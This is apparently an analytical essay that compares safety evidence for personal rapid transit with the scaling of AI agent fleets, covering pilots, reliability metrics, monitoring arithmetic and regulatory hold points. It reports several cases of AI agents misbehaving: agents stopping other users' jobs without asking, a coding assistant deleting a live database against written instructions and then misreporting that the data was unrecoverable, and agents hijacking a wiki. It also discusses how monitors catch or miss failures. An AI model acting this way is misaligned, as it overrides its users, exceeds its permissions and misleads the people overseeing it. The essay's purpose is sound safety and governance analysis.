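| Calendar of a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

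In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips where one person had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The computing budget results show most clearly what a small pilot would miss. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took some action during the night, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop, but a four-agent trial would have given little sign that most of a larger team would do nothing. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a firm that measured only the total work done would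 have seen it as an improvement.

Runs in the meal and trip setting failed for a different reason. The person's request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of runs, but the agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent for rerunning them. Giving one lead agent sole control of the checkout did no better than a rerun, although a lead agent had helped greatly with the computing budget.

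At the clinic, better instructions were enough. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, a higher rate than the coordinator achieved. So teams of agents are not bound to perform worse. But the remedies were specific to each setting, and the researchers found them by watching the teams fail. A firm whose pilot was too small for a failure to appear would not know which remedy it needed.

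### Reliability measurements and what developers publish

A pilot normally reports how often an agent succeeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a firm also needs to know whether the agent behaves consistently when a task is repeated, copes with small changes, recognises when it is likely to fail and keeps its mistakes minor. Their Princeton study measured twelve such properties for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks five times.

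To measure consistency, they calculated an agent's success rate p on each task and scored the task as

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the models had only modest scores, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little.

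The models handled broken connections and error messages well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the same instruction. A pilot with a few hundred customers covers only some of the ways people phrase a request. On the research tasks, the models also became no better at telling their successes from their failures. Agents need that ability if a firm plans to have them pass doubtful cases to a person.

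The newest models broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare, though the sample is too small to show how rare. The airline tasks gave only 130 runs per model, so even a model with no serious violations in those runs could have a true rate of about 2 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one program to run the models on each set of tasks, and newer models have come out since. Their main practical point does not depend on the exact scores. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own.

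Buyers could rely less on their own pilots if developers published safety tests. The AI Agent Index, which covers agents available at the end of 2025, is the most systematic check of whether they do. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and that there was no information about outside testing for 23. Half of the developers had published a general safety framework. Developers may have run tests that they did not publish. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and the AI Agent Index records that 23 per cent replied and only four sent substantive comments.

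Many of the existing results concern the underlying model. Leon Staufer, the lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that critical behaviour comes from "the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". In the sepsis experiment, the same agents also behaved differently in a team. A firm that deploys a team of agents based on a model's published safety tests is therefore using evidence about a component to support a claim about a network.

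### Whether firms can catch and stop a faulty fleet

Defenders of rapid deployment reply that software agents don't need the evidence that vehicles need, because firms can monitor, correct and withdraw agents much faster than vehicles. This argument has considerable merit. Programs can record every action an agent takes, an operator can halt thousands of agents with one command, and a firm can often undo the damage from a backup. The operator of a PRT network with a faulty guideway design would have had none of these options.

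An incident in July 2025 partly supports the reply. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an assistant from Replit that writes and runs programs. According to his public account, it deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives after he had told it in writing to make no more changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive apologised within days and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as one in which an agent seemed capable in testing but failed in use.

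The correction was quick, and the lasting damage was small. But the written instruction did not prevent the deletion, and the agent's report of the damage was wrong, so Lemkin had to check for himself. He recovered the data because a backup existed. A backup cannot undo a payment to a stranger, a leaked medical record or a message that thousands of customers have already read.

How much harm a fleet does before anyone notices depends on monitoring. Suppose reviewers check a small random fraction f of all tasks and recognise every failure they see. The chance that they miss k failures in a row is about e^(−fk), which falls to 5 per cent when

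k = 3 / f

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. A rarer fault takes longer to find, but the agents make about the same number of mistakes in the meantime. If 10,000 agents each complete six tasks an hour and reviewers check 100 of those 60,000 tasks, f is 1/600 and k is 1,800. If the fleet grew a hundredfold with the same number of reviewers, k would rise to 180,000 failures before the firm could be confident of noticing one. In a pilot where people check every task, they catch the first failure.

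Automatic monitors can read every task, which would reduce k to a handful if they recognised most failures. Whether they do is an open question for each kind of fault. The reviewing agents in the sepsis experiment ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed and did not reliably restore safe behaviour. Simple mechanical checks, such as the rule that blocked an order while messages were unread, did better where they applied, but someone has to foresee a failure to write a rule for it.

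Quick correction is also less unique to software agents than the reply suggests. Waymo updates its whole fleet by download, yet federal regulators found that most of the school bus violations they counted came after the update meant to stop them. Outsiders also don't necessarily hear about a fault once it is found. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in spring 2026, an incident that became public only in September.

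Stopping the agents disrupts a firm's work, and the disruption grows as the firm comes to depend on them. During a pilot, the employees who used to do the work are usually still there and can take it back the same afternoon. In McKinsey's survey, 14 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, and 39 per cent expected it to do so in the next. The airport at Dallas kept buses on standby for the days when AIRTRANS stopped. A firm without enough staff to take the work back may keep running a fleet it has doubts about while it looks for the fault.

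## Does the comparison between transit networks and agent fleets hold?

PRT cabins and software agents have little in common as machines. The case for comparing them is about evidence, and in particular about how people come to believe that a large system will be safe when they have seen only a small one. It has five steps:

1. Studies and simulations supported claims about large PRT networks.
2. Demonstrations tested easier conditions than the ones in those claims.
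3. The claims about large networks therefore stayed unverified.
4. Many claims about fleets of agents rest on the same kinds of evidence.
5. People should therefore not rely on such claims until someone has tested them at the relevant scale.

The steps about PRT are mostly sound, though they prove less than they seem to. The inference from PRT cabins to autonomous agents holds for many claims about software but fails for some claims about robotaxis. The conclusion is too strong as stated.

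### What the PRT record can support

Some of the PRT analysts made safety claims, although they mainly calculated ridership, cost and capacity, and most of them wanted full-size tests before a city built anything. HUD expected PRT to be many times safer than cars. Anderson wrote in 1996 that the Aerospace Corporation had "by computer simulations proved the feasibility of operating large PRT networks", with cabins as little as a sixth of a second apart. Such a network is feasible only if it is safe, so this was also a claim about safety.

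The demonstrations nearly always tested easier conditions than the claims covered. Engineers of Japan's CVS simulated a network of 1,000 vehicles but built only 60. British engineers became confident that Cabtrack could run at a headway of 0.6 seconds, but they got no further than a one-fifth-scale model. In the 1960s Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory worked out how vehicles in a system called Urbmobile could safely run half a second to a second apart, but nobody built the system. Cabinentaxi is the main exception. Its full-size cabins ran at half-second headways, but only in a small fleet on a test track.

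These projects are mostly well known, so they may be a biased sample. Anderson complained that almost every investment analyst old enough to remember 1972 knew about the control failure on a train of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. He said very few knew about the automated lines at Seattle-Tacoma airport and Duke University, which had run for two decades without a sensational accident. The bias is probably small for PRT itself, because there are so few working lines and test tracks that the famous ones make up most of them.

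PRT is a severely biased sample of driverless systems in general, because no city built it and its large-scale claims were therefore bound to stay unverified. An estimate of how often pilots lead to safe large systems would also have to count airport shuttles, robotaxis and even rockets. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years and lost only one booster by his count.

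The most damaging objection to the comparison is that PRT projects usually ended because sponsors ran out of money or changed their minds, so the safety claims were neither confirmed nor refuted. If a citywide network had opened and its cabins had collided, PRT would be evidence that small tests mislead. Because none opened, PRT can't be used to estimate how often such claims turn out to be false. Its history does show that favourable studies and a good record on small lines can accumulate for fifty years without anyone finding out whether the large system would be safe.

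Engineers accept some untested designs based on calculation. A new bridge can open even if no identical bridge has been built, because its designers know from long experience how steel and concrete behave under load. The PRT calculations, however, depended on quantities nobody had measured, such as how abruptly a failing cabin could stop.

Robotaxis are a more useful example than PRT of a safeguard that worked on a small scale and failed on a large one. Waymo's remote checks overloaded its staff during the San Francisco power cut. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Brooks thinks they were a debugging feature, which engineers would normally hope to make unnecessary before a large deployment. On either account, the checks had a good record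 until both the fleet and the outage were large.

### Robotaxis and software agents

Robotaxis are also the best counterexample to the inference from PRT to agents. Waymo's pilot led to growth, and the company measured its injury rates as it grew. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about safety that this growth has not ended. But the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets no longer rests on the kind of evidence PRT had. Waymo did have that kind of evidence for the claim that its cars could handle closed freeway lanes, and that claim failed twice. The comparison therefore has to be made claim by claim, since one company can have strong evidence for one claim and little for another.

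Gourgey's comparison of PRT with robotaxis is the fullest published, and it mainly covers service and money. He treats streets as a substitute for guideways and argues that the robotaxi companies succeeded by starting with the automation, which did not yet exist when PRT's designers needed it. He also considers Morgantown a poor blueprint for a city because it has a few fixed stops and a captive ridership. Fichter doubted that driverless vehicles could share streets with ordinary traffic. Waymo's injury record suggests that he was too pessimistic, although a guideway would have prevented problems like the blocked junctions and the school bus violations.

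Software agents are less like PRT. Cabins interact physically, while software agents interact through shared data and tools. PRT designers often imagined one central computer controlling all the cabins, whereas software agents usually have no controller that sees everything. This difference in control is smaller for Cabinentaxi, whose designers considered central timing but chose asynchronous control, in which cabins adjust to the traffic around them, because it coped better with stoppages.

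The physical difference matters more, because a cabin can hit only the cabins near it. A network of 64,000 cabins has about 64,000 pairs of leader and follower, and a braking test on one pair gives evidence about all of them. Agents that share a file or a booking system can each affect any of the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in agents creates about 11,000 times as many pairs that could interfere. Most of those pairs will never interfere, but a tester cannot tell in advance which will. This difference makes the analogy looser, but it also makes a small pilot weaker evidence for software than it was for cabins.

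However, a firm can collect much of the missing evidence on a copy of its own systems. Tests on the copy will miss some failures that involve real customers or other companies' agents, but they can show whether the firm's own agents interfere with each other.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has compared software agents with driverless cars. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, after which he thought the technology was very close. He called what followed a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, from 90 to 99 per cent and then to 99.9, takes about the same amount of work. He thought the same would hold for software that other people depend on, where one mistake can leak millions of personal records.

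The evidence gets harder to collect even if the engineering does not. By the 3/n rule, a firm needs ten times as many failure-free tasks to support each additional nine of reliability. A large fleet can also fail often though each agent rarely does. If each agent made one catastrophic mistake per seven years of continuous running, a fleet of 10,000 would make one about every six hours.

Patel reasonably objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Moving an agent into a new kind of work might then be like sending a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability models have without further work. Models have improved a great deal since that conversation, which favours Patel on how fast agents can become useful. But his objection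 is about how long it takes to make a system work, and a firm still has to find out how safe it is in each new setting. In the insurers' study, for example, Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied widely between cities.

### Elevators and other comparisons

Journalists have compared driverless cars with elevators, as Fichter did with PRT. Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Are Like Elevators* (2015) describes the car as "another magic box with buttons in it". In a radio report the same year, Henn said automatic elevators existed by about 1900, but the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with them. Recorded voices and a red stop button helped reassure people.

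That history is about trust, and people can trust a machine more or less than its safety warrants. The elevator is more useful here as a case in which a small test is nearly enough. Ten thousand elevators run in separate shafts, so what an inspector learns from one applies to the others of the same design, except for failures with a shared cause, such as a power cut. This is nearly true of agents that each work alone on unrelated files, but not of agents that share a budget or a calendar.

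AI governance researchers more often draw on industries that grew large. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that they use nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines and finance as comparisons. These examples have the opposite bias to PRT, because people built all of them and learned to regulate them. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a study by Vermeer, which found that past governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering offers partial lessons for AI but no complete template.

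The same caution has come up in medicine, where reformers often copy airlines. *Health Care, Aviation, and Ecosystems*, an article in a psychology journal, argues that an analogy with an engineered system captures only some aspects of health care, which in part resembles an ecosystem. An agent that reads email from strangers works in a much more open system than a PRT guideway, so the PRT comparison is a poor guide to what will go wrong with the agent.

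### Whether to wait for full-scale tests

The rule that nobody should rely on a claim until it has been tested at the relevant scale is often impossible to follow, because the only full-scale test is full-scale use. Under a strict version of the rule, Waymo would have had to stay at 100 cars for decades to test its claims about road deaths.

Waiting also does harm when the new system is safer than the old one. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles compared with human drivers, or about 620 a year at 200 million miles a year. A fleet of 100 cars would avoid about 15 a year.

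Airlines also operated long before flying was as safe as it is now. Higgins (2025) estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, and that the risk of dying on a US airline over the past five years was almost zero. *Beyond Training* attributes part of aviation's success to independent investigators, reporting rules that keep accident reports separate from liability, and heavy investment in learning from each failure.

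This is a strong reason to let a technology grow before anyone has proved every claim about it, but only if failures come a few at a time, so that investigators can find the cause of one before the others happen, and outsiders hear about them. Aircraft accidents usually meet both conditions. A faulty update can affect every agent in a fleet on the same day, and the Cruise case showed that an operator may describe its own accident incompletely.

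The conclusion still holds if it applies to claims rather than to growth itself. A firm can expand based on what it has tested, as long as it doesn't treat the results as evidence about conditions it didn't test. For example, Waymo's injury record was a good reason to put more cars on city streets but not to open freeway service.

### If guideways had cost nothing

PRT never faced this problem because its cost stopped it first. If guideways had been free and instant to build in 1974, several of the cancelled projects would probably have gone ahead, and Los Angeles might have ordered its 64,000 cabins. The city would have had simulations, calculations of what passengers could survive and results from a few test tracks, but no experience of even a hundred cabins merging at short headways. An inspector might have insisted on the brick-wall criterion, and then a safety rule would have decided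 the matter instead of a budget.

The example is flawed because free guideways would have removed much of the reason for short headways. By the earlier figures, four lines that met the brick-wall criterion would carry about as many people as one line with cabins half a second apart, and a city with free guideways could build four wherever the streets had room. But the network would still be untested, including the junctions, the empty cabins and the breakdowns. Similarly, a firm with cheap software agents has little need to push any one agent to its limits, because it can add more, but how the agents behave together is still untested.

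Free guideways would also have made testing cheaper, since a developer could have built a practice network in the desert. It would have been easier both to gather safety evidence and to expose passengers to risk. But because only passenger service earns fares, the developer would have had more reason to open lines than to test them.

Las Vegas has come close to trying this. Elon Musk's Boring Company is digging a network of car tunnels there, called the Vegas Loop, largely at its own expense. ProPublica reported in January 2025 that a local environmentalist thought politicians saw it as "a free option". The tourism authority paid for a 0.8-mile pilot, which opened in April 2021, and was already urging the city and county to approve 68 miles with 104 stations. Within months the authority's head told the county that the company had proved how great the system was, and the county voted unanimously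 for a 50-year agreement. One commissioner, Marilyn Kirkpatrick, later opposed an expansion because so little of the network existed.

The Boring Company says the finished Loop will carry 90,000 passengers an hour. Human Transit's *Las Vegas* found no sign of the analysis that a publicly funded project would have had to provide. *Elon Musk's Boring Company raises $3B at $23B valuation, led by UAE* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Loop had carried just over four million people in total by September 2026. At the promised rate, the finished network would carry that many in about 45 hours.

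The county also dropped a permit that had required the operator to report serious injuries and deaths, though it can still inspect the system and review annual outside audits. The Loop is evidence about how networks get approved, not about PRT's safety claims, because people drive its cars. Officials accepted a very short pilot as proof that a very large system would work when the network seemed to cost the public nothing.

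Even so, the Loop has grown slowly. The company had finished only about five miles by early 2025, and *Boring Co.'s Vegas Loop Paradise Road Expansion Not Approved* (Focal News, November 2026) reported that a two-mile extension still needed a county certificate before it could open. Digging takes years, which gives officials time to notice problems and change their minds, but a firm can copy software agents without that delay.

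## Where safety assurance should be required before a fleet expands

A regulator can impose a delay where construction does not. British rail inspectors planned to do this with ULTra, which now runs at Heathrow. According to the developer, they were willing to accept cabins one second apart only after an initial period of successful running with cabins more than two seconds apart.

The two-second figure is about the headway ULTra would need to meet the old brick-wall criterion at its top speed of 40 kilometres an hour. A 3-metre cabin that brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second needs 1.9 seconds. Those braking figures are illustrative, but if ULTra's were similar, the system could have opened under that criterion and moved to shorter gaps once evidence justified dropping it.

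The inspectors' condition was a hold point, a stage beyond which a project may not go until a named reviewer has accepted specified evidence. Builders use a hold point before pouring concrete, for example, because an inspector has to check the steel bars inside the mould while they are still visible. Work can continue while an ordinary inspection looks for faults, but at a hold point it stops until the reviewer agrees to continue.

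### How ULTra won approval

The Railway Inspectorate had to approve ULTra, although ULTra was not a railway and no existing rulebook fitted it. *Certification experiences of ULTra PRT and 2gtthere PRT vendors* (Koren, Lohmann and Davis, 2012) explains that ULTra and the Inspectorate solved this by jointly choosing a panel of independent experts. ULTra paid the experts but could not dismiss them, and the Inspectorate agreed in advance to endorse whatever they decided.

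The panel checked ULTra line by line against the American standard for automated people movers. Where ULTra did not comply, the panel could agree unanimously that the clause did not apply and that ULTra met the clause's purpose in another way. If there was any doubt, the panel could demand a risk calculation or a demonstration. If that failed, ULTra had to change the design.

At Masdar, the customer hired the assessors, who reported to Abu Dhabi's transport department. Lohmann, who worked for the supplier, says the company had to test every fault that it and the reviewers could think of, such as a loose wire. This testing was thorough, but it could not cover faults nobody thought of. Davis, a certification specialist, adds that the standard failure analysis covers only single failures, so it can miss a shared cause that disables several parts at once.

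Heathrow then opened in steps. *Preparing for PRT Operations at Heathrow Airport* describes tests of single components, single vehicles and several vehicles together, all before anyone rode. Railway Gazette International reported that airport staff travelled first, followed by a limited number of air passengers, before the full service of 21 pods began.

This sequence was good at finding common faults, but it produced little evidence about short headways. *PRT Developments* (Lowson, 2012), a talk by ULTra's founder, reports about 134,000 journeys from May to November 2011 in roughly 4,600 hours of operation, or one journey every two minutes across the whole system. The pods could have run for years at headways above two seconds while hardly ever following each other closely. A better condition would have been based on the number of relevant events. For example, if 300 emergency stops with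 another cabin two seconds behind had all ended without contact, the true collision rate in such stops would very probably be below 1 per cent.

According to The Engineer's *Inside Heathrow's pod cars*, the airport's owner said a successful trial could lead to a network of about 350 vehicles and 50 stations. Passengers could then have made 2,450 different trips instead of six. Lowson reported that simulations of up to 1,000 vehicles were satisfactory, but said more intensive use would need technology for shorter headways.

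Davis warns that a certificate covers only the system the reviewers analysed, and that changes to hardware, software or procedures may invalidate it. He does not list fleet size among those changes. Some British approvals also come up for renewal on a schedule. *Safety Certificate* (2023), issued by the British rail regulator, ORR, covers a separate system at Heathrow, the people mover between the Terminal 5 buildings. It replaced a certificate that, judging by its number, dates from 2018. Periodic review is useful, but a fleet can grow a great deal in the five years between certificates.

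### Five places for a hold point

The most familiar point at which to require safety assurance is before first public use. The evidence would be tests of parts, then of one unit, then of several together, along with a failure analysis that outsiders have read. A panel like ULTra's is a good judge of this evidence, since few public authorities employ the right specialists. For PRT, the evidence was expensive to produce. *Viability of Personal Rapid Transit In New Jersey* (Carnegie and Hoffman, 2007), a study for the state legislature, reports an estimate of $50 million to $100 million over three years for a development programme with a small test track. A software company can replay 3,000 old customer requests on a copy of its systems for very little money, and if this turns up no problems, it may be enough while a person still checks every action.

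The second is when the human backup leaves. The reviewer needs a log of every correction the safety driver or supervising employee made during the trial, and an estimate of what would have happened without each one. For software agents, a cleaner method is to have a person and an agent decide the same cases separately and compare the answers. At two minutes a case, 30,000 cases take 1,000 hours, about six months' work for one employee. If the comparison finds no serious errors by the agent, its true rate of serious errors is probably below one in 10,000 cases. The manager whose budget benefits from the saved wages should not judge the results.

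Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for checking depends on the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and what tools and memory the agent has. A firm could therefore stop checking summaries quite early and keep a person in charge of bank transfers.

A hold point could also apply when a fleet's size or density exceeds what anyone has tested. Ordinary service reveals shared faults slowly, however large the fleet, so reviewers can get evidence faster by causing failures deliberately. They can cut the power to part of a network, send a faulty update to a test fleet, or make every unit ask for help in the same minute. The operator holds the data, so outside reviewers need access to its logs.

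A larger fleet also costs more to monitor. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

When a fleet's operating conditions widen, the reviewer needs evidence from the new conditions. Before approving Waymo's freeway service, for example, a regulator could have asked for 300 staged lane closures with different cones, signs and lighting. If no car entered a closed lane, the failure rate in closures of those kinds would very probably be below 1 per cent. The test would have required a closed road and some weeks of work, a much smaller burden than withdrawing the service nationwide. The regulator that approved the old conditions is the natural choice to judge the new evidence, since it knows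 what the first approval assumed.

Relaxing a safety criterion is the easiest change to overlook, because the vehicles or programs may look the same afterwards. The evidence has to cover whatever the old rule made it unnecessary to know, which for ULTra was how abruptly a failing cabin could stop. The developer can gather this evidence while the old rule is still in force, but gives up capacity in the meantime. Keeping vehicles two seconds apart instead of one halves the number of people a line can carry, though a line with one journey every two minutes doesn't need the extra capacity. Developers gain most from a relaxed rule, so it is sensible to require unanimity, as ULTra's panel did before setting a clause aside.

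### Rules for automated vehicles

California already has several of these hold points. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission separately licenses companies to carry passengers, and it distinguishes pilots from full service and cars with a driver from those without. An operator must declare the roads, speeds and weather its cars can handle, and it needs approval to expand beyond them.

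In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring a modest amount of evidence, at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash support an upper limit of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. A hundred cars driving as much as Waymo's would cover 50,000 miles in four days. Testing over that distance can reveal that a car often stalls or brakes for no reason, but it cannot show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

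California's permits set no fleet size at which the operator must produce new evidence of safety. The DMV can limit a fleet's size after something has gone wrong. In August 2023, after several collisions, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Six weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The smaller fleet made such an accident less likely but did not correct the software that caused it.

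Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard above that of the average human driver. Ministers must write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The Act makes a company answerable for each authorised vehicle, requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge on board, and obliges ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act does not make approval depend on the number of vehicles, but its aim of safer roads overall would give ministers a reason to look at a fleet's combined effect.

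UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping followed a path like the one planned for ULTra. It first covered motorway driving at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In June 2022 regulators voted to raise the limit to 130, a speed at which braking distance is 4.7 times as long. Mercedes-Benz had started selling the first car approved under the regulation only a month earlier, so regulators cannot have had much evidence from customers' cars. Approving a system in stages provides safety evidence only if somebody collects it between the stages. UN regulators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, built around a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

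UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, also requires a safety case, with independent assessment. The developer must state its claims, support them, and measure in service whether its assumptions still hold, but the standard does not set a minimum level of safety. These measurements could indirectly reveal that a fleet has grown too large. For example, if a robotaxi company's safety case assumes that a remote worker answers every request within ten seconds, the company has to track that delay, and would find that the assumption no longer held if the fleet outgrew its staff. This works only if the company included the assumption in its safety case.

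### Rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, as well as a report when they release a new model, and they must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

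No official has to accept that review, so SB 53 requires disclosure but creates no hold point. New York and Illinois have similar rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 large developers in New York must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises over the past year, but the company could multiply its agents a thousandfold between audits.

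| Rule | What triggers a review or report | Who judges | Does the number of agents or vehicles trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California robotaxi permits | Testing, removing the driver, public service, wider conditions | Two state agencies | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorising a vehicle, licensing an operator | Ministers and their officials | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Approving a vehicle type | National approval authorities | No |
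| UL 4600 | A new or changed safety case | Independent assessor | Only if the safety case assumes a number |
| California SB 53 | New model, extensive internal use, serious incident | The company itself | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publishing a framework, serious incident | The company itself; the state can fine it | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar, from 2028 | Independent auditor | No |
| OpenAI's internal reviews | Moving from research to staff use to release | The company, with some outside testers | No |

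A few rules elsewhere do take numbers into account. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk partly because of its reach, and presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A firm that runs 50,000 agents counts as one user. When the EU first approved fully driverless vehicles in 2022, it limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year, and American law has long limited manufacturers to selling 2,500 vehicles a year under an exemption from federal safety standards. Reaching one of these caps does not start a review of the evidence.

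Most of the AI rules depend on the developer's size or the amount of computing used to train the model. Neither changes when a customer runs more copies. These laws usually don't cover the customer, since it has not trained a model.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Companies can set hold points for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving from one stage to the next.

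During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure, which OpenAI treats as a major increase in danger. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions, and it replays records of real programming work to see how the model behaves. For public release, the company runs more tests, publishes a report of the results and, for the most capable models, has outsiders test them too.

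These reviews match hold points for first use and for wider conditions fairly well. Reviewing the move to staff use is especially valuable, because an agent with access to a company's own systems can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers internal use in only some cases.

The number of agents triggers none of the reviews, although the document gives a reason why it should. To explain why research needs strict controls, OpenAI says it had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. That was a research run, so the largest team may run before the model has passed the tests for staff use or release.

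The judges are less independent than ULTra's panel was. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company has been rewriting that framework since August 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a program, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside. These reviewers cannot stop a release, even if they can publish criticism. The program's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which ULTra's contract settled by forbidding the developer to dismiss its reviewers.

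OpenAI's paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### The dispute over early and late evidence

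An early hold point can block the trial that would produce the evidence it requires. Carnegie and Hoffman concluded that only a fully operational system could demonstrate the benefits of PRT, and that PRT was not yet ready for public deployment. They added that choosing between competing designs might take several demonstration systems. Developing all four of the designs they examined in detail, at $50 million to $100 million each, could have cost $200 million to $400 million. A state that required operating evidence before allowing any operation would never have received it, much as federal grants for proven hardware left PRT without a first buyer.

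An early hold point can also lock in the wrong test. Japan's CVS reportedly failed to get a licence under rules written for railways. California's utilities commission, which now licenses robotaxi services, maintained that its rail rules applied to PRT, which would have required headways as long as a railway's. But the same commission decided that its light-rail rules did not suit the driverless AirTrain at San Francisco airport, and asked for a safety plan and regular site visits instead. ULTra's panel was similarly free to judge the purpose of a clause. The AirTrain and ULTra cases suggest that an unsuitable rule does the most harm when nobody has the authority to set it aside.

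Defenders of early hold points can accept all this for ordinary faults, which show up a few at a time as a fleet grows. Their argument depends on correlated failures, where the evidence comes at the same time as the damage. Holding the fleet at a smaller size makes the first such failure smaller, though it does not make the fault less likely.

A simple calculation shows when such a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a firm postpones expansion by T days. Each extra agent would have produced a value of b a day, and would do damage h if the fault struck the expanded fleet. The fault has a probability q of appearing on any day, and the firm repairs it after the first occurrence. Waiting pays if

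h × (1 − e^(−qT)) > b × T

If the fault appears on one day in 100, a 300-day wait has a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. That wait is worthwhile only if the damage per agent exceeds the value the agent would produce in about 316 days. Even a very short wait is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds 100 days of that value. For an agent that produces $50 a day, the 100-day threshold is $5,000, far more than a few wrong refunds would cost but possibly less than a leaked set of medical records would.

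Deliberate tests change the result. If two weeks of drills have an even chance of exposing the fault, the hold is worthwhile once the damage exceeds 28 days of value, or $1,400 in the same example. The calculation measures harm in money and assumes that the firm recognises the fault and repairs it properly, which Waymo's repeated updates show is not guaranteed. Still, it suggests that both sides are partly right, because simply waiting is often a poor use of a hold point, but a short hold with demanding tests can be worth its cost even for moderate harm.

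The two sides also disagree less if the first hold point is easy to pass. A trial limited to 50 agents or 20 cars, with a person watching and only reversible actions, needs little prior evidence because it cannot do much damage. The standard of evidence should rise as people remove those limits, and whoever removes a limit should have to show why it is no longer necessary.

### A firm that grows from 50 agents to 50,000

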